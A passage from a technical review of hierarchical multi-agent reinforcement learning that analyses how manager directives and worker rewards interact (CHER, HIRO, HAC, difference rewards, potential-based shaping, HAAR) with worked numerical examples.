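The manager's reward can itself be a poor measure of what the system's owner wants. Suppose each unit machine 1 draws causes 4 worth of wear, which the task reward leaves out. The manager still chooses 6 and 2 and records a total of 52. After subtracting wear, that split is worth only 28 to the owner, while 4 and 4 would be worth 32. Both levels score as well as they can, so finding the problem requires a check against something outside the hierarchy's own records, such as the repair bill.

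A more detailed reward creates more opportunities for this kind of error. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, the manager's reward can combine workflow completion, time, cost and quality, using weights that estimate the stakeholder's preferences. It can also subtract penalties for breaking constraints.

Credit assignment can also introduce errors. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a three-level system in which a manager sends goals to sub-managers, each with its own group of workers. The system scores a goal by the rewards of the workers that were in the group when the manager sent it. If a worker moves to another group before the goal expires, its later results still count towards the old goal. The lower levels' rewards derive from those above, and the workers have no direct access to the environment's reward, so a credit assignment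 error at the top can affect every level.

### Directive error and worker deviation

When a hierarchy performs badly, it is useful to know how much of the loss comes from its directives and how much from workers departing from them. Let V* be the best value the system could attain, V_c the value if every worker complied exactly, and V the value it actually obtains. The total loss is then

V* − V = (V* − V_c) + (V_c − V).

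The first bracket is the directive error and the second is the worker deviation. Complying exactly means maximizing the directive reward and ignoring everything else. All three values must measure what the owner wants, because otherwise a wrong reward for the manager would not appear as a loss.

Directive error is never negative, because no directives can do better than the best attainable value. Worker deviation is negative when workers get a better result by departing from their directives than they would have by following them. Rauba and colleagues use the economists' term "agency loss" for the whole gap between intended and actual outcomes. They attribute it to private information combined with divergent goals, but part of it may come from workers following bad directives.

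Missing information, a wrong reward for the manager and a poor directive reward lead mainly to directive error. A directive reward is poor if a worker can maximise it and still take the wrong door. Local rewards cause worker deviation. Harm between workers can be either type of failure. It is worker deviation if machine 1 takes power allotted to machine 2, but directive error if the manager sends two robots through one doorway.

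Workers cannot comply exactly with an infeasible directive, so defining V_c for one requires a convention. One option is to define V_c as the value when workers come as close to complying as they physically can. The unavoidable shortfall then counts as directive error, and any shortfall that more training would remove counts as worker deviation. V_c is straightforward to measure in a simulator, where scripted workers that comply exactly can replace the learned ones. It is much harder to measure in a deployed system. Estimating it only from the occasions when workers complied is risky, because those may have been the easy ones.

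### A directive that goes out of date

Suppose machine 1's bearing wears out and a₁ falls from 10 to 4. The manager receives no information about the change and keeps sending targets of 6 and 2. With all 8 units in use, total output is now 25 − (x₁ − 3)², so the best split is 3 and 5. The table shows several possible outcomes.

| Machine 1 draws | Machine 2 draws | Machine 1 output | Machine 2 output | Total |
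|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 25 |

Exact compliance yields 16, so the directive error is 25 − 16 = 9. If machine 1 draws 4 units instead of its target, the amount at which its own output now peaks, the total rises to 18. The worker deviation is 16 − 18 = −2, and the total loss falls to 7. If machine 2 then takes the 2 units left over, the total reaches 24 and the deviation becomes −8.

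Stricter enforcement would make things worse in this case. Suppose machine 1's reward is its own output minus a penalty for every unit it misses its target by. With no penalty, it draws 4 units. With a penalty of 1 per unit, it draws 5, and the total is 17.5 if machine 2 stays at 2. A penalty of 2 or more keeps machine 1 at 6 and brings the total back down to 16.

Letting workers use their own judgement is not a sound general rule, because it can also lower the total. If a₂ for the original machines rises from 6 to 10 instead, the best split is 4 and 4, for a total of 64, and exact compliance with the old targets yields 60. If machine 2 acts on its new information and draws first, it takes all 8 units and the total drops to 48. The directive error is 4 and the worker deviation is 12. In both cases, a machine used information the manager lacked to raise its own output. Machine 1 did so by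 giving up power, while machine 2 took power that would have produced more at machine 1.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar question for a robot that takes orders from a person. It shows that if the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that tries to infer and serve the person's underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. The robot performs worse when it has the wrong model of what the person cares about or how rational the person is. Machine 2 illustrates this danger, since it has no model of what its power is worth to machine 1. The paper suggests that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

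### Control loss in taller hierarchies

With more than two levels, small departures can accumulate. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this idea to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If α is the same at every handover, a hierarchy with n levels has n − 1 handovers and carries out

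αⁿ⁻¹

of what the top level intended. With α = 0.9, three levels carry out 81% and four levels 73%.

In the simplest version, each manager has s subordinates, so n levels provide sⁿ⁻¹ production workers and an output of (αs)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding a level multiplies the number of workers by s and each worker's output by α. Suppose a worker's output is worth 2 with no control loss, and the worker costs 1 including a share of the supervisors' pay. With α = 0.9, that output is worth 1.06 after six handovers and 0.96 after seven, so a firm with seven handovers would lose money, and the most profitable size is smaller still.

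Williamson drew on experiments in which people passed a message or drawing along a chain. In one, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people copied it in turn (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). Williamson held that such losses of information occur even when everyone has the same objectives, and that conflicting objectives make them worse.

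The model assumes that losses multiply from level to level and that nobody systematically corrects them. It takes α as given and constant over time. Mookherjee (2009) notes in *Incentives in Hierarchies* that opportunism by subordinates partly motivated Williamson's formal model but was not included in it. Economists have since tried to derive control loss from incentives, but Mookherjee judged that they had not fully succeeded.

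Learned agents break several of these assumptions. Training changes α, which may start near zero, rise as the workers learn and fall again when the manager begins issuing unfamiliar directives. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also let α vary, in a simulation of one superior and one subordinate whose messages are always slightly garbled. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 decision periods. This result depends heavily on their choice to make the superior's poor questions do disproportionate damage to the subordinate's answers. When answer quality was proportional to question quality, control did not collapse.

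Learned workers can also correct errors. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could prevent losses from building up, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true if the worker has only the message, but a machine with its own sensors has another source of information, which is how machine 1 could improve on its order. Workers may also correct one another. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives control loss from a theory of how people influence each other in networks, and shows that ties between people at the same level can limit it. The benefit grows with the number of subordinates each superior has, provided superiors keep their influence over them.

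Multiplying by α at every handover also assumes that each level loses a new share of what it receives. This may not hold if every level runs the same language model. If that model misreads the same 10% of orders at every level, any order it passes on correctly at the first handover is passed on correctly at the rest, and 90% of orders reach the workers intact regardless of the number of levels. The fraction of an order that workers carry out doesn't determine how useful the result is, either. A subagent that satisfies nine of ten requirements may have done nearly all the useful work, or none of it if the tenth requirement was to leave the customer database alone.

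## Making the manager account for what its workers can do

A manager could avoid many failed directives if it accounted for what its workers can do. The task return alone does not distinguish a bad directive from one the worker has not yet learned to carry out. This makes the manager's problem hardest early in training, when the worker can carry out almost nothing. Repeating directives and training the worker first both help, but including the worker's result in the manager's objective is more direct.

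### Adding the worker's return

In CHER, the method that Kreidieh and colleagues propose, the manager maximises

V + λU,

where V is the task return, U is the worker's return from its directive reward and λ is a small positive weight. Setting λ to 0 gives the standard objective. The worker still maximises U alone.

Suppose the manager tells the robot to move 5 metres, the robot moves 3, and its directive reward is minus the distance left. U is then −2, and the manager scores V − 2λ. If the robot completed a different directive that earned the same V, the manager would score V. When two directives earn equal task returns, the manager therefore scores higher with the one that the worker can follow.

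The added term does not fully resolve the ambiguity. It favours the directive that the robot completed, which is now known to be worth only V, over the one it missed, which might be worth much more once the robot improves. But because the term makes the manager mostly send directives that the worker can already follow, the task returns reflect the directives themselves. The penalty on harder directives shrinks as the worker improves. The worker may never practise directives that the manager has stopped sending, although random exploration by the manager reduces this risk.

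### How the gradient passes through the directive

In standard training, the directive reaches the worker as a fixed set of numbers. CHER treats it as a connection between the two networks, which makes it possible to calculate how a small change in the manager's weights would change the worker's return. The manager's update is then the gradient of V plus

λ × (change in g per change in the manager's weights) × (change in U per change in g),

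where g is the directive. The last factor has two parts. Moving the target changes the directive reward even if the worker acts exactly as before. For a robot that stops at 3 metres, bringing the target in from 5 metres to 4.9 raises the reward from −2 to −1.9. Moving the target also changes what the worker does, and the worker's critic estimates how the new action would affect its later directive rewards. The worker's own weights stay fixed during this step.

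Vezhnevets and colleagues found that a manager did badly when it learned only from gradients passed back through the worker. In CHER, the manager still has its own critic to estimate the task return, and only the λ-weighted part of its gradient comes through the worker. The derivation covers deterministic policies, and Kreidieh and colleagues left stochastic policies to future work.

### Experiments with CHER

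Kreidieh and colleagues ran each algorithm with 10 random seeds on simulated robots and road traffic. The table gives the highest average returns in two of the tasks.

| Task | λ | With the added term | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather | 0.01 | 4.10 ± 0.18 | 3.04 ± 0.54 |
| Single-lane highway | 0.02 | 4546 ± 431 | 3852 ± 200 |

In Ant Gather, a four-legged robot gains 1 point for each of eight apples it collects and loses 1 for each of eight bombs, so the added term was worth about one more apple per episode. In the highway task, a learned policy controls some of the cars on a congested road and is rewarded for high overall speed and penalized for hard acceleration. Under CHER, these cars left gaps that stopped waves of braking from travelling the length of the road. The other methods did not improve on ordinary human driving. In both tasks, CHER at first learned more slowly than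 the standard hierarchy.

In a maze, with λ = 0.005, CHER had no advantage when the target was straight ahead. It learned to reach targets around the corner several hundred thousand steps sooner than the standard hierarchy, and needed about as much experience as HIRO. In a task where a two-legged robot dribbles a ball, it needed half as many steps as HIRO.

Kreidieh and colleagues also measured less change in the worker's policy during training under CHER, which means less non-stationarity for the manager. They support the finding with a theorem that limits how far the results of a directive can shift when the worker's policy changes by a given amount. The limit contains a factor that can grow exponentially with k, the number of steps per directive. If the worker's most likely action is twice as probable as its least likely one, and the bound on the environment's transition probabilities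 is 1, the factor for k = 10 is about a million, although the quantity being limited can never exceed 1. λ also doesn't appear in the theorem, so the evidence that CHER reduces non-stationarity comes from the measurements.

### Choosing λ

A robot that always covers 80% of the distance requested shows why λ matters. If the task return is the distance covered, a request for g metres earns V = 0.8g and U = −0.2g, and the manager's objective is

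(0.8 − 0.2λ)g.

The manager's best directive is the longest move available when λ is below 4, and staying in place when λ is above 4, because staying in place is the only directive the robot follows perfectly. The threshold depends on the scale of the two rewards, so a value of λ that works in one task may be far too large in another.

In Ant Gather, very small values of λ improved the worker's return but not the task return. Moderate values slowed early learning but gave the best final results, while larger ones slowed learning throughout or stopped it. The worker's return was not much higher at these large values than at the best λ, so the manager lost task return for little extra compliance. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in a related method. When the weight was too large, the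 manager kept proposing trivial goals and never reached the final one.

### Relabelling past goals

HIRO replaces the targets in the manager's old records with ones that suit the current worker, and leaves the manager's objective unchanged. For each record, it considers ten candidates: the original target, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random targets close to that change. It picks the target that would bring the current worker closest to repeating the recorded actions.

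*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports that HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at Ant Push, where the agent must push a block out of the way, and 66% at Ant Fall, where it must push a block into a chasm and cross it. These figures average the best policies from ten runs. Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks.

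Freezing the worker after 2 million steps of practice also removes the non-stationarity the manager faces. This worked better than HIRO in Ant Gather, where the robot needs similar movements throughout. It did worse than HIRO on the harder tasks, where the robot needs different movements at different stages and a frozen worker cannot learn them.

Relabelling also means that the manager gets no direct update for the target it originally chose. If HIRO replaces a target of 5 metres with one of 3, the manager learns about the 3-metre target instead. Liu and Jing (2026) address this in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*. The physical result of a single action does not depend on the directive behind it, so they use the record of one step to help evaluate any directive. Their method, HTB, estimates what a chosen directive is worth under the current worker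 while tracking how many steps remain before the manager's next decision, and combines these estimates with returns relabelled as in HIRO.

Over five paired runs, HTB succeeded in 32.8% of attempts at Ant Fall and HIRO in 9.6%, a difference with a 95% interval of 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. In Ant Push, HTB averaged 14% and HIRO 0%, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Liu and Jing used their own implementation of HIRO, which did far worse than the 66% and 92% published for the two tasks in 2018. Different definitions of success may explain part of that gap. The experiment is good evidence that HTB improves on this implementation, but weaker evidence that it would beat a well-tuned HIRO.

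### Hindsight and subgoal tests

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced HAC, a method that trains the manager as if its worker were already perfect. If the manager sets point A as the goal and the worker ends up at point B, HAC records that the manager set B and the worker reached it. A perfect worker would have produced that record, so it stays valid however much the real worker changes. HAC also creates records that replace the goal the agent was pursuing with a state it reached, so that each level has some successes to learn from even when real ones are rare.

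These records contain only goals that the worker reached, so the manager could still overvalue goals far out of range. HAC therefore tests some goals, and if the current worker cannot reach one within a set number of attempts, it adds a record with a penalty for the manager (*Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning*, 2020). This penalty is also a coupling term because it makes the manager's objective depend on the worker's result.

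HAC needs a manager's reward that depends only on where the worker ends up. Levy and colleagues used −1 for every manager step that did not reach the final goal and 0 for one that did. Liu and Jing point out that this requirement excludes many tasks. Two workers might reach the same point after collecting rewards of 1 and 10, and we cannot tell from the endpoint alone which reward a perfect worker would have collected.

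Comparisons between HAC and HIRO conflict. Levy and colleagues found that HAC did better on three robot tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that HIRO's relabelling worked better than HAC's in a U-shaped maze, although both learned faster than a hierarchy without relabelling. HAC failed at ball dribbling in Kreidieh and colleagues' experiments, but they had replaced the worker's success-or-failure reward with one based on distance. In Ant Gather, adding CHER's term improved HAC, but CHER alone did better still. The ranking seems to depend heavily on the task and on how each group implemented the methods.

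### Limits on how far away a goal can be

A manager could also avoid impossible goals by considering only nearby ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define the distance d from one state to another as the smallest expected number of steps that any policy would need. A point on the far side of a wall may be one metre away but 40 steps away by this measure. The manager's reward loses

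η × max(d/k − 1, 0),

where η is a weight and k is the number of steps before the next directive. With k = 10, a goal 15 steps away costs 0.5η, while any goal within 10 steps costs nothing.

Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting the manager to subgoals the worker can reach within k steps need not rule out the best behaviour. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the worker is optimal. An optimal worker heading for a distant goal passes through some state after k steps. If the manager names that state instead, the worker takes the same k actions. The proof does not cover environments with random outcomes, but the method still beat HIRO when the researchers added noise to the robot's position.

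Computing d exactly is about as hard as training an optimal worker, so their system learns only whether two states are within k steps of each other. It fits a network to examples collected from the agent's movements at different stages of training. Over five runs per task, the method matched HIRO in a simple maze and beat it on the other tasks. It also did better than giving the manager a negative reward for distant goals, as HAC does, probably because the network's gradient indicates which way to move the goal.

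Large values of η generally worked well, unlike large values of λ in CHER. This is probably because every goal within k steps has the same penalty of zero, so a larger η doesn't push the manager toward trivial goals. But the limit depends on the best possible worker, so a goal that an expert can reach in ten steps may still be far beyond a beginner.

### Penalising the gap between a worker and a better one

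Singh and colleagues bring the current worker's ability back into the manager's objective by adding

λ(u − u*),

where u is the return the current worker expects from a directive and u* is the return the best possible worker would expect. Calculating u* is expensive, so in practice they approximate it by giving the worker's value network a set number of extra updates. The penalty is large when the worker has not yet learned to follow a directive and disappears when no worker could do better. It therefore comes closer than CHER's term to measuring how much the worker still has to learn. But Singh and colleagues reward the worker only for reaching its goal, so u and u* are both zero for an impossible goal, and the exact formula does not penalise it.

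Their method, DIPPER, also replaces the manager's usual training with comparisons. It takes pairs of recorded directive sequences, prefers the one in which the robot was at the final goal more often, and makes the manager more likely to issue the directives in that sequence. Singh and colleagues argue that this avoids non-stationarity because the preferences do not change as the worker learns. But each fixed preference reflects what an earlier version of the worker could do, so a directive that once led to failure may now succeed.

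Singh and colleagues report that DIPPER improved on other methods by up to 40% on three robot-arm tasks, using five seeds and giving every method the same human demonstration. DIPPER also did better than a version without the added term. HAC and two other methods beat it in an easier maze.

Some newer methods use uncertainty instead of the worker's expected return. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals*, Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2025) generate goals with a diffusion model and regularise it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. They report better results from less experience than earlier hierarchical methods on continuous-control benchmarks. *S3* argues that the manager should learn to predict what its worker will do. It says hindsight methods treat only the symptoms of non-stationarity, because they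 make the worker appear stable without teaching the manager which goals the worker can reliably reach.

### Shortfalls that training does not remove

Many of these methods assume that a worker misses its target because it is inexperienced or the target is too far away. More training will not remove a shortfall caused by a local reward, such as machine 1's wear penalty. With a directive reward of −(x₁ − g)²/2 and a penalty of 1 per unit, a request for 6 units yields 5. The table shows what a manager would learn from this shortfall.

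| Method | What the manager learns | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO | A request for 6 yields 5 | Yes |
| HAC's hindsight record | A request for 5 yields 5 | No, it yields 4 |
| HAC's subgoal test | A request for 6 fails | Yes, but so does almost every other request |
| Adjacency limit | 6 units are within reach | Yes, but the machine will not draw them |

The effect of CHER depends on what U includes. If U includes only the directive reward, it is −½ for any target of at least 1 unit, and the added term does not affect the manager's choice among those targets. If U also includes the wear penalty, each extra unit requested lowers it by another point, so the manager sets a lower target. This is an improvement if wear does real harm that the task reward leaves out. If the task reward already includes wear, the manager counts it twice and sets the target too low.

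### From one worker to many

All of these experiments had one worker per manager, even the highway task, where a single worker policy controlled all the automated cars. With several workers, a directive can also fail because another worker interferes.

The simplest way to extend CHER to several workers is to maximise V + λ(U₁ + … + Uₙ). The added term then grows with the number of workers, so a λ tuned for one worker may be too large for ten. Averaging the workers' returns prevents this growth, but one impossible directive among ten then has little effect on the total.

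Working out which directive to change is harder. Suppose the manager tells machine 1 to draw 6 units and machine 2 to draw 4 from the supply of 8. If machine 2 draws first, machine 1 falls 2 units short. A gradient passed only through machine 1's directive would lower its target to 4, for a total output of 48. Lowering machine 2's target to 2 instead would give 52. To account for machine 2's effect on the supply, machine 1's critic would need to observe machine 2's directive or action, much as MADDPG's critics observe the other agents.

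HIRO's relabelling should carry over more easily. If each worker acts only on its own directive and observations, the system can relabel each directive separately. Ten workers with ten candidate directives each then require 100 checks instead of 10¹⁰. If the new directives reproduce every worker's recorded actions, the recorded outcome still applies. HAC's hindsight records have a similar advantage, since the workers have already reached those goals together. However, collisions and other costs along the way would break HAC's rule that only the endpoint matters.

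Adjacency limits only partly carry over to teams of robots. Two robots may each be able to get through a doorway in ten steps, but not both at once. Checking their goals jointly would detect this conflict, but the number of joint positions, like the number of joint actions, grows exponentially with the number of robots. Separate limits for each robot can still rule out goals that are too far for it to reach, but the manager needs another way to detect conflicts between robots.

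## Making workers account for the overall result

Even when a manager sends only achievable directives, workers need rewards that favor following them. Designers usually add a coupling term to the worker's reward. This term can depend on how well the worker follows the directive or on the result the directive was meant to produce.

### A penalty for departing from the directive

Suppose a machine receives the directive g and draws x units. With a deviation penalty, its reward is

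ax − x²/2 − (μ/2)(x − g)²,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. One more unit adds a − x to the machine's output and μ(x − g) to its penalty. The machine's reward peaks where the two are equal, which gives

x = (a + μg)/(1 + μ).

This is a weighted average of g and a, the amount the machine would draw if left to itself. With μ = 3, the directive has three quarters of the weight.

The overshoot, x − g, is (a − g)/(1 + μ). For both machines a − g is 4, so each tries to draw 4/(1 + μ) units too many. No finite μ removes the overshoot, because the penalty for going slightly past the target is close to zero while the extra power is still worth about 4 per unit. A flat penalty of at least 4 per unit of deviation would hold both machines exactly on target, but the designer would have to know that figure.

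The table shows the effect of μ when machine 1 draws first and machine 2 takes what it can from the rest. The last column shows the worn-bearing case, in which a₁ has fallen to 4 but the manager still sends targets of 6 and 2.

| μ | Overshoot per machine | Total overuse | Total output, healthy | Total output, worn bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 24 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 48 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 51 | 18.75 |
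| 9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 51.84 | 17.16 |

The first three columns show what healthy machines try to draw rather than what they receive, because the supply can deliver at most 8 units. A stronger penalty brings the healthy machines close to the best total of 52, but it also holds a worn machine to a target that no longer suits it. Raising μ from 1 to 9 gains 3.84 when the machines are healthy and loses 3.84 when one is worn, so the increase is worthwhile only if the directive is up to date more than half the time.

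### Mixing in the task reward

Another option is to reward the worker partly for the overall result. If machine 1's reward gives weight 1 − β to its own output and β to the total, it comes to

(machine 1's output) + β × (machine 2's output).

When machine 1 draws first and machine 2 takes the rest, machine 1's best draw is (10 + 2β)/(1 + β), capped at the total supply of 8 units. Any β below one third has no effect, because machine 1 still takes the whole supply. At β = ½ it draws 7.33 units, and at β = 1 it draws 6, the best amount for the system.

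With β = 1, the machine needs no directive. If its bearing wears out, its best draw falls to 3 units, which again gives the best split, even though the manager has no information about the bearing. But the machine has to learn how its draw affects machine 2's output, and this gets harder as the team grows.

### One reward for the whole team

A shared reward can lead to free-riding, in which a worker benefits from the others' efforts without contributing. Suppose ten workers split the team's output equally, and each unit of effort adds 1 to the output but subtracts 0.5 from the payoff of the worker who makes it. That worker's share of the added output is only 0.1, so it does best by idling. Yet the team would be better off by 5 if all ten put in a unit of effort than if all ten idled.

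Rewarding every worker for the full output, instead of a tenth of it, removes the incentive to idle but does not make the reward easy to learn from. If the ten contributions vary independently and by the same amount, each worker accounts for only a tenth of the variance in its own learning signal. A worker that happens to idle while the other nine do well receives a high reward, and the update makes idling more likely. These errors average out eventually, but a worker needs about ten times as many episodes to learn the effect of its own actions as it would if scored only on its own contribution. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes slow learning in teams to the same cause, which shows up as high variance in the workers' advantage estimates.

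Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from a global reward needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. With local rewards, some algorithms can perform well with a number that grows only logarithmically. But local rewards bring back the original conflict, since each worker may ignore the harm it does to others.

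In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) train each worker on the team's total reward, but leave out other workers' rewards until that worker's action could have affected them. If two robots are in separate rooms and cannot interact for 20 steps, neither learns from the rewards the other receives in that time. The omitted rewards could not have depended on the action, so dropping them removes noise without changing the expected update. For ten workers that never affect one another, Le and Ta's upper bound on the number of samples needed is a tenth of the bound for the standard method. This advantage shrinks as the workers become more closely connected. The method requires knowing or learning which workers can affect which others.

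### The difference one worker makes

A difference reward isolates a worker's contribution by subtracting what the team would have achieved without it:

Dᵢ = (team result) − (team result without worker i).

"Without" usually means that the worker takes a default action, such as doing nothing. If ten workers contribute independently, the subtraction cancels the other nine workers' contributions and their noise.

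If nothing the worker does can affect the subtracted term, the difference reward Dᵢ leaves the worker's best policy unchanged for any given policies of the other workers, because any change the worker makes that raises Dᵢ raises the team result by the same amount. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls rewards "factored" when a worker cannot raise its own reward at the team's expense. A shared team reward is factored too, but according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, difference rewards are usually far easier to learn from, and they stay factored whichever fixed default the designer chooses.

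A designer can easily break the condition, as the two machines show. If machine 1 draws 8 units first, it leaves none for machine 2, and the total is 48. If the subtracted term is calculated with machine 2's draw held at its actual value of zero, that term is also zero, and machine 1 receives 48. Drawing 6 units would raise the total to 52 but earn machine 1 only 52 − 10 = 42, so machine 1 earns more by taking everything.

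The correct comparison is with what machine 2 would have produced without machine 1, which is 18. Machine 1 then receives 34 for drawing 6 units and 30 for drawing 8. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives the general rule that the comparison must reset everything the worker affects, as if the worker "had never existed".

The same error can occur over time. Suppose a worker can do nothing or repair a machine. Repairing it reduces the team's reward by 1 on that step and adds 10 on the next, whatever the worker then does. Ignoring discounting, the repair increases the team's total reward by 9. But if the system calculates a separate difference reward at each step, with doing nothing as the default, the worker receives −1 for the repair. It receives zero on the next step, because the machine already works and the team would have earned the 10 without the worker's latest action. The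 worker therefore learns not to repair anything. Comparing the whole episode with one in which the worker never acts gives the correct figure of 9.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) uses a step-by-step version that replaces the fixed default with an average over the worker's current policy. The paper gives a proof that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged, but the proof relies on the subtracted term being independent of the worker's current action. This is true for the current step but can fail for later steps, because the action may change the states in which those steps occur. In the repair example, the paper's update would push the worker towards doing nothing.

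COMA, an earlier method, avoids this problem by applying the subtraction to Q-values, which already include later consequences. The Q-value is 9 for repairing and 0 for doing nothing, so the worker learns to repair. *Learning Explicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that COMA's subtraction reduces variance without changing the expected update. However, COMA has to learn a Q-value for every combination of the workers' actions, which Castellini and colleagues consider hard with more than a few agents. Their method needs only the reward function, or a network trained to predict the reward. They report that it can significantly outperform other policy-gradient methods, particularly in larger teams, so the method may still be useful where actions have few delayed effects.

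Difference rewards, like a shared reward, can also leave a team stuck in poor joint behavior. If lifting a box takes two robots and neither is lifting, a robot that tries alone adds nothing to the team result and receives nothing, even though the best outcome is for both to lift.

### Potential-based shaping

Shaping adds rewards to help a worker learn faster, but careless shaping can change what it learns. For example, a robot that earns a point for every step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping back can collect points forever by walking back and forth.

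Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the discounted sum of these terms is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) and the final potential remain. If the final potential is zero, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whatever the worker does, so the best policy stays the same. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), which leaves their order unchanged. If the potential also depends on the action, the order can change, and the agent has to add the potential back before choosing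 an action.

In the repair example, a designer could give the repaired state a potential of 10 and every other state zero. The worker then receives −1 + 10 = 9 for the repair and 10 − 10 = 0 for the next step. The total is still 9, but the worker finds out immediately that the repair was worthwhile.

The guarantee requires Φ to depend only on the state, the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the worker, and the potential to be zero when the episode ends. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless. In a hierarchy, the potential may depend on the directive if the worker observes it. But when the manager changes the directive, the shaping term has to use the new directive for Φ(s′). Otherwise the potentials no longer cancel,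 and a worker could gain reward by causing the manager to change the directive.

Shaping preserves the best policy for the worker's basic reward, so it cannot resolve a conflict between levels if that reward is wrong. The values added at the two doors corrected the choice of Dietterich's robot only because they differed at the end of the subtask. A potential that was zero at both doors would have left its choice wrong.

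With several workers, the guarantee applies to equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium, even when each player has its own potential and reward. It also proves that any other form of shaping can fail to preserve them in some game. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria no matter how many of the agents use it.

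*ARMS* (2026) shows that a wider class of rewards is safe when actions have predictable results. Any change of reward then preserves the equilibria if it keeps each agent's possible trajectories in the same order of preference. When results are unpredictable, this order doesn't determine which gamble is better on average. For example, an even chance of 0 or 10 is better on average than a certain 4. Taking the square root of each reward keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the gamble is then worth about 1.6 on average and the certain option is worth 2. Other workers that act randomly also create gambles, so the condition is harder to meet in a team.

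Shaping that preserves the equilibria can still affect which one the workers reach. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values are the potentials. Shaping therefore works like a first guess at the Q-values. For the robots beside the box, a good guess could be enough to get both of them lifting, while a poor one could keep them idle.

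### Rewards from the manager's advantage

A hierarchy already has a natural source of potentials in the manager's estimate of how much return to expect from each state. Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, used it in a method called HAAR. The manager chooses one of several skills for the worker to use for k steps. The worker's reward on each of those steps is an equal share of the manager's advantage:

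(1/k) × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is the task reward over the whole interval, s and s′ are the states at its start and end, and V is the manager's value estimate.

Suppose the manager's estimate of the return is 20. Over ten steps the robot collects a reward of 3, and the estimate of the remaining return is then 21. Ignoring discounting, the advantage is 3 + 21 − 20 = 4. This is split equally over the ten steps, so each gets a reward of 0.4, whether it was clumsy or good.

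Apart from the division by k, this reward is the task reward plus a shaping term with V as the potential. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the task return minus the manager's first estimate. The worker cannot change that estimate, so it maximizes its total reward by maximizing the task return.

Such a reward would also correct the robot's choice of door. The robot needs 8 moves through the lower door and 6 through the upper one. If it always takes the lower door, the manager's estimate of the return becomes −8. Leaving by the lower door then gives an advantage of −2 − 6 + 8 = 0, while the upper door gives −4 − 2 + 8 = 2. The manager's estimates provide the door values that the designer would otherwise have had to work out.

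Li and colleagues proved that training on this reward steadily improves the task return if each level's learning algorithm steadily improves that level's own objective, one level stays fixed while the other learns, and both discount factors are close to 1. The approximation also requires that k is not very large. In their experiments, they did not keep one level fixed, but updated both from the same batch of experience. In a maze test, this was about twice as fast as alternating between the levels and reached the same final success rate.

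The robots in these experiments had joint sensors and a range finder but no coordinates. HIRO and HAC therefore did no better than a flat agent, which almost never solved the mazes. HAAR reached nearly 100% success with a swimming robot in fewer than 200 training rounds. It also learned faster and achieved better final results than a method that kept the same pre-trained skills frozen. Each result is an average of five runs.

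HAAR still depends on useful estimates from the manager. Li and colleagues gave the worker six pre-trained skills so that the manager would have some early successes. HAAR also beat the frozen-skill method when both started from random skills, though it did better with pre-training.

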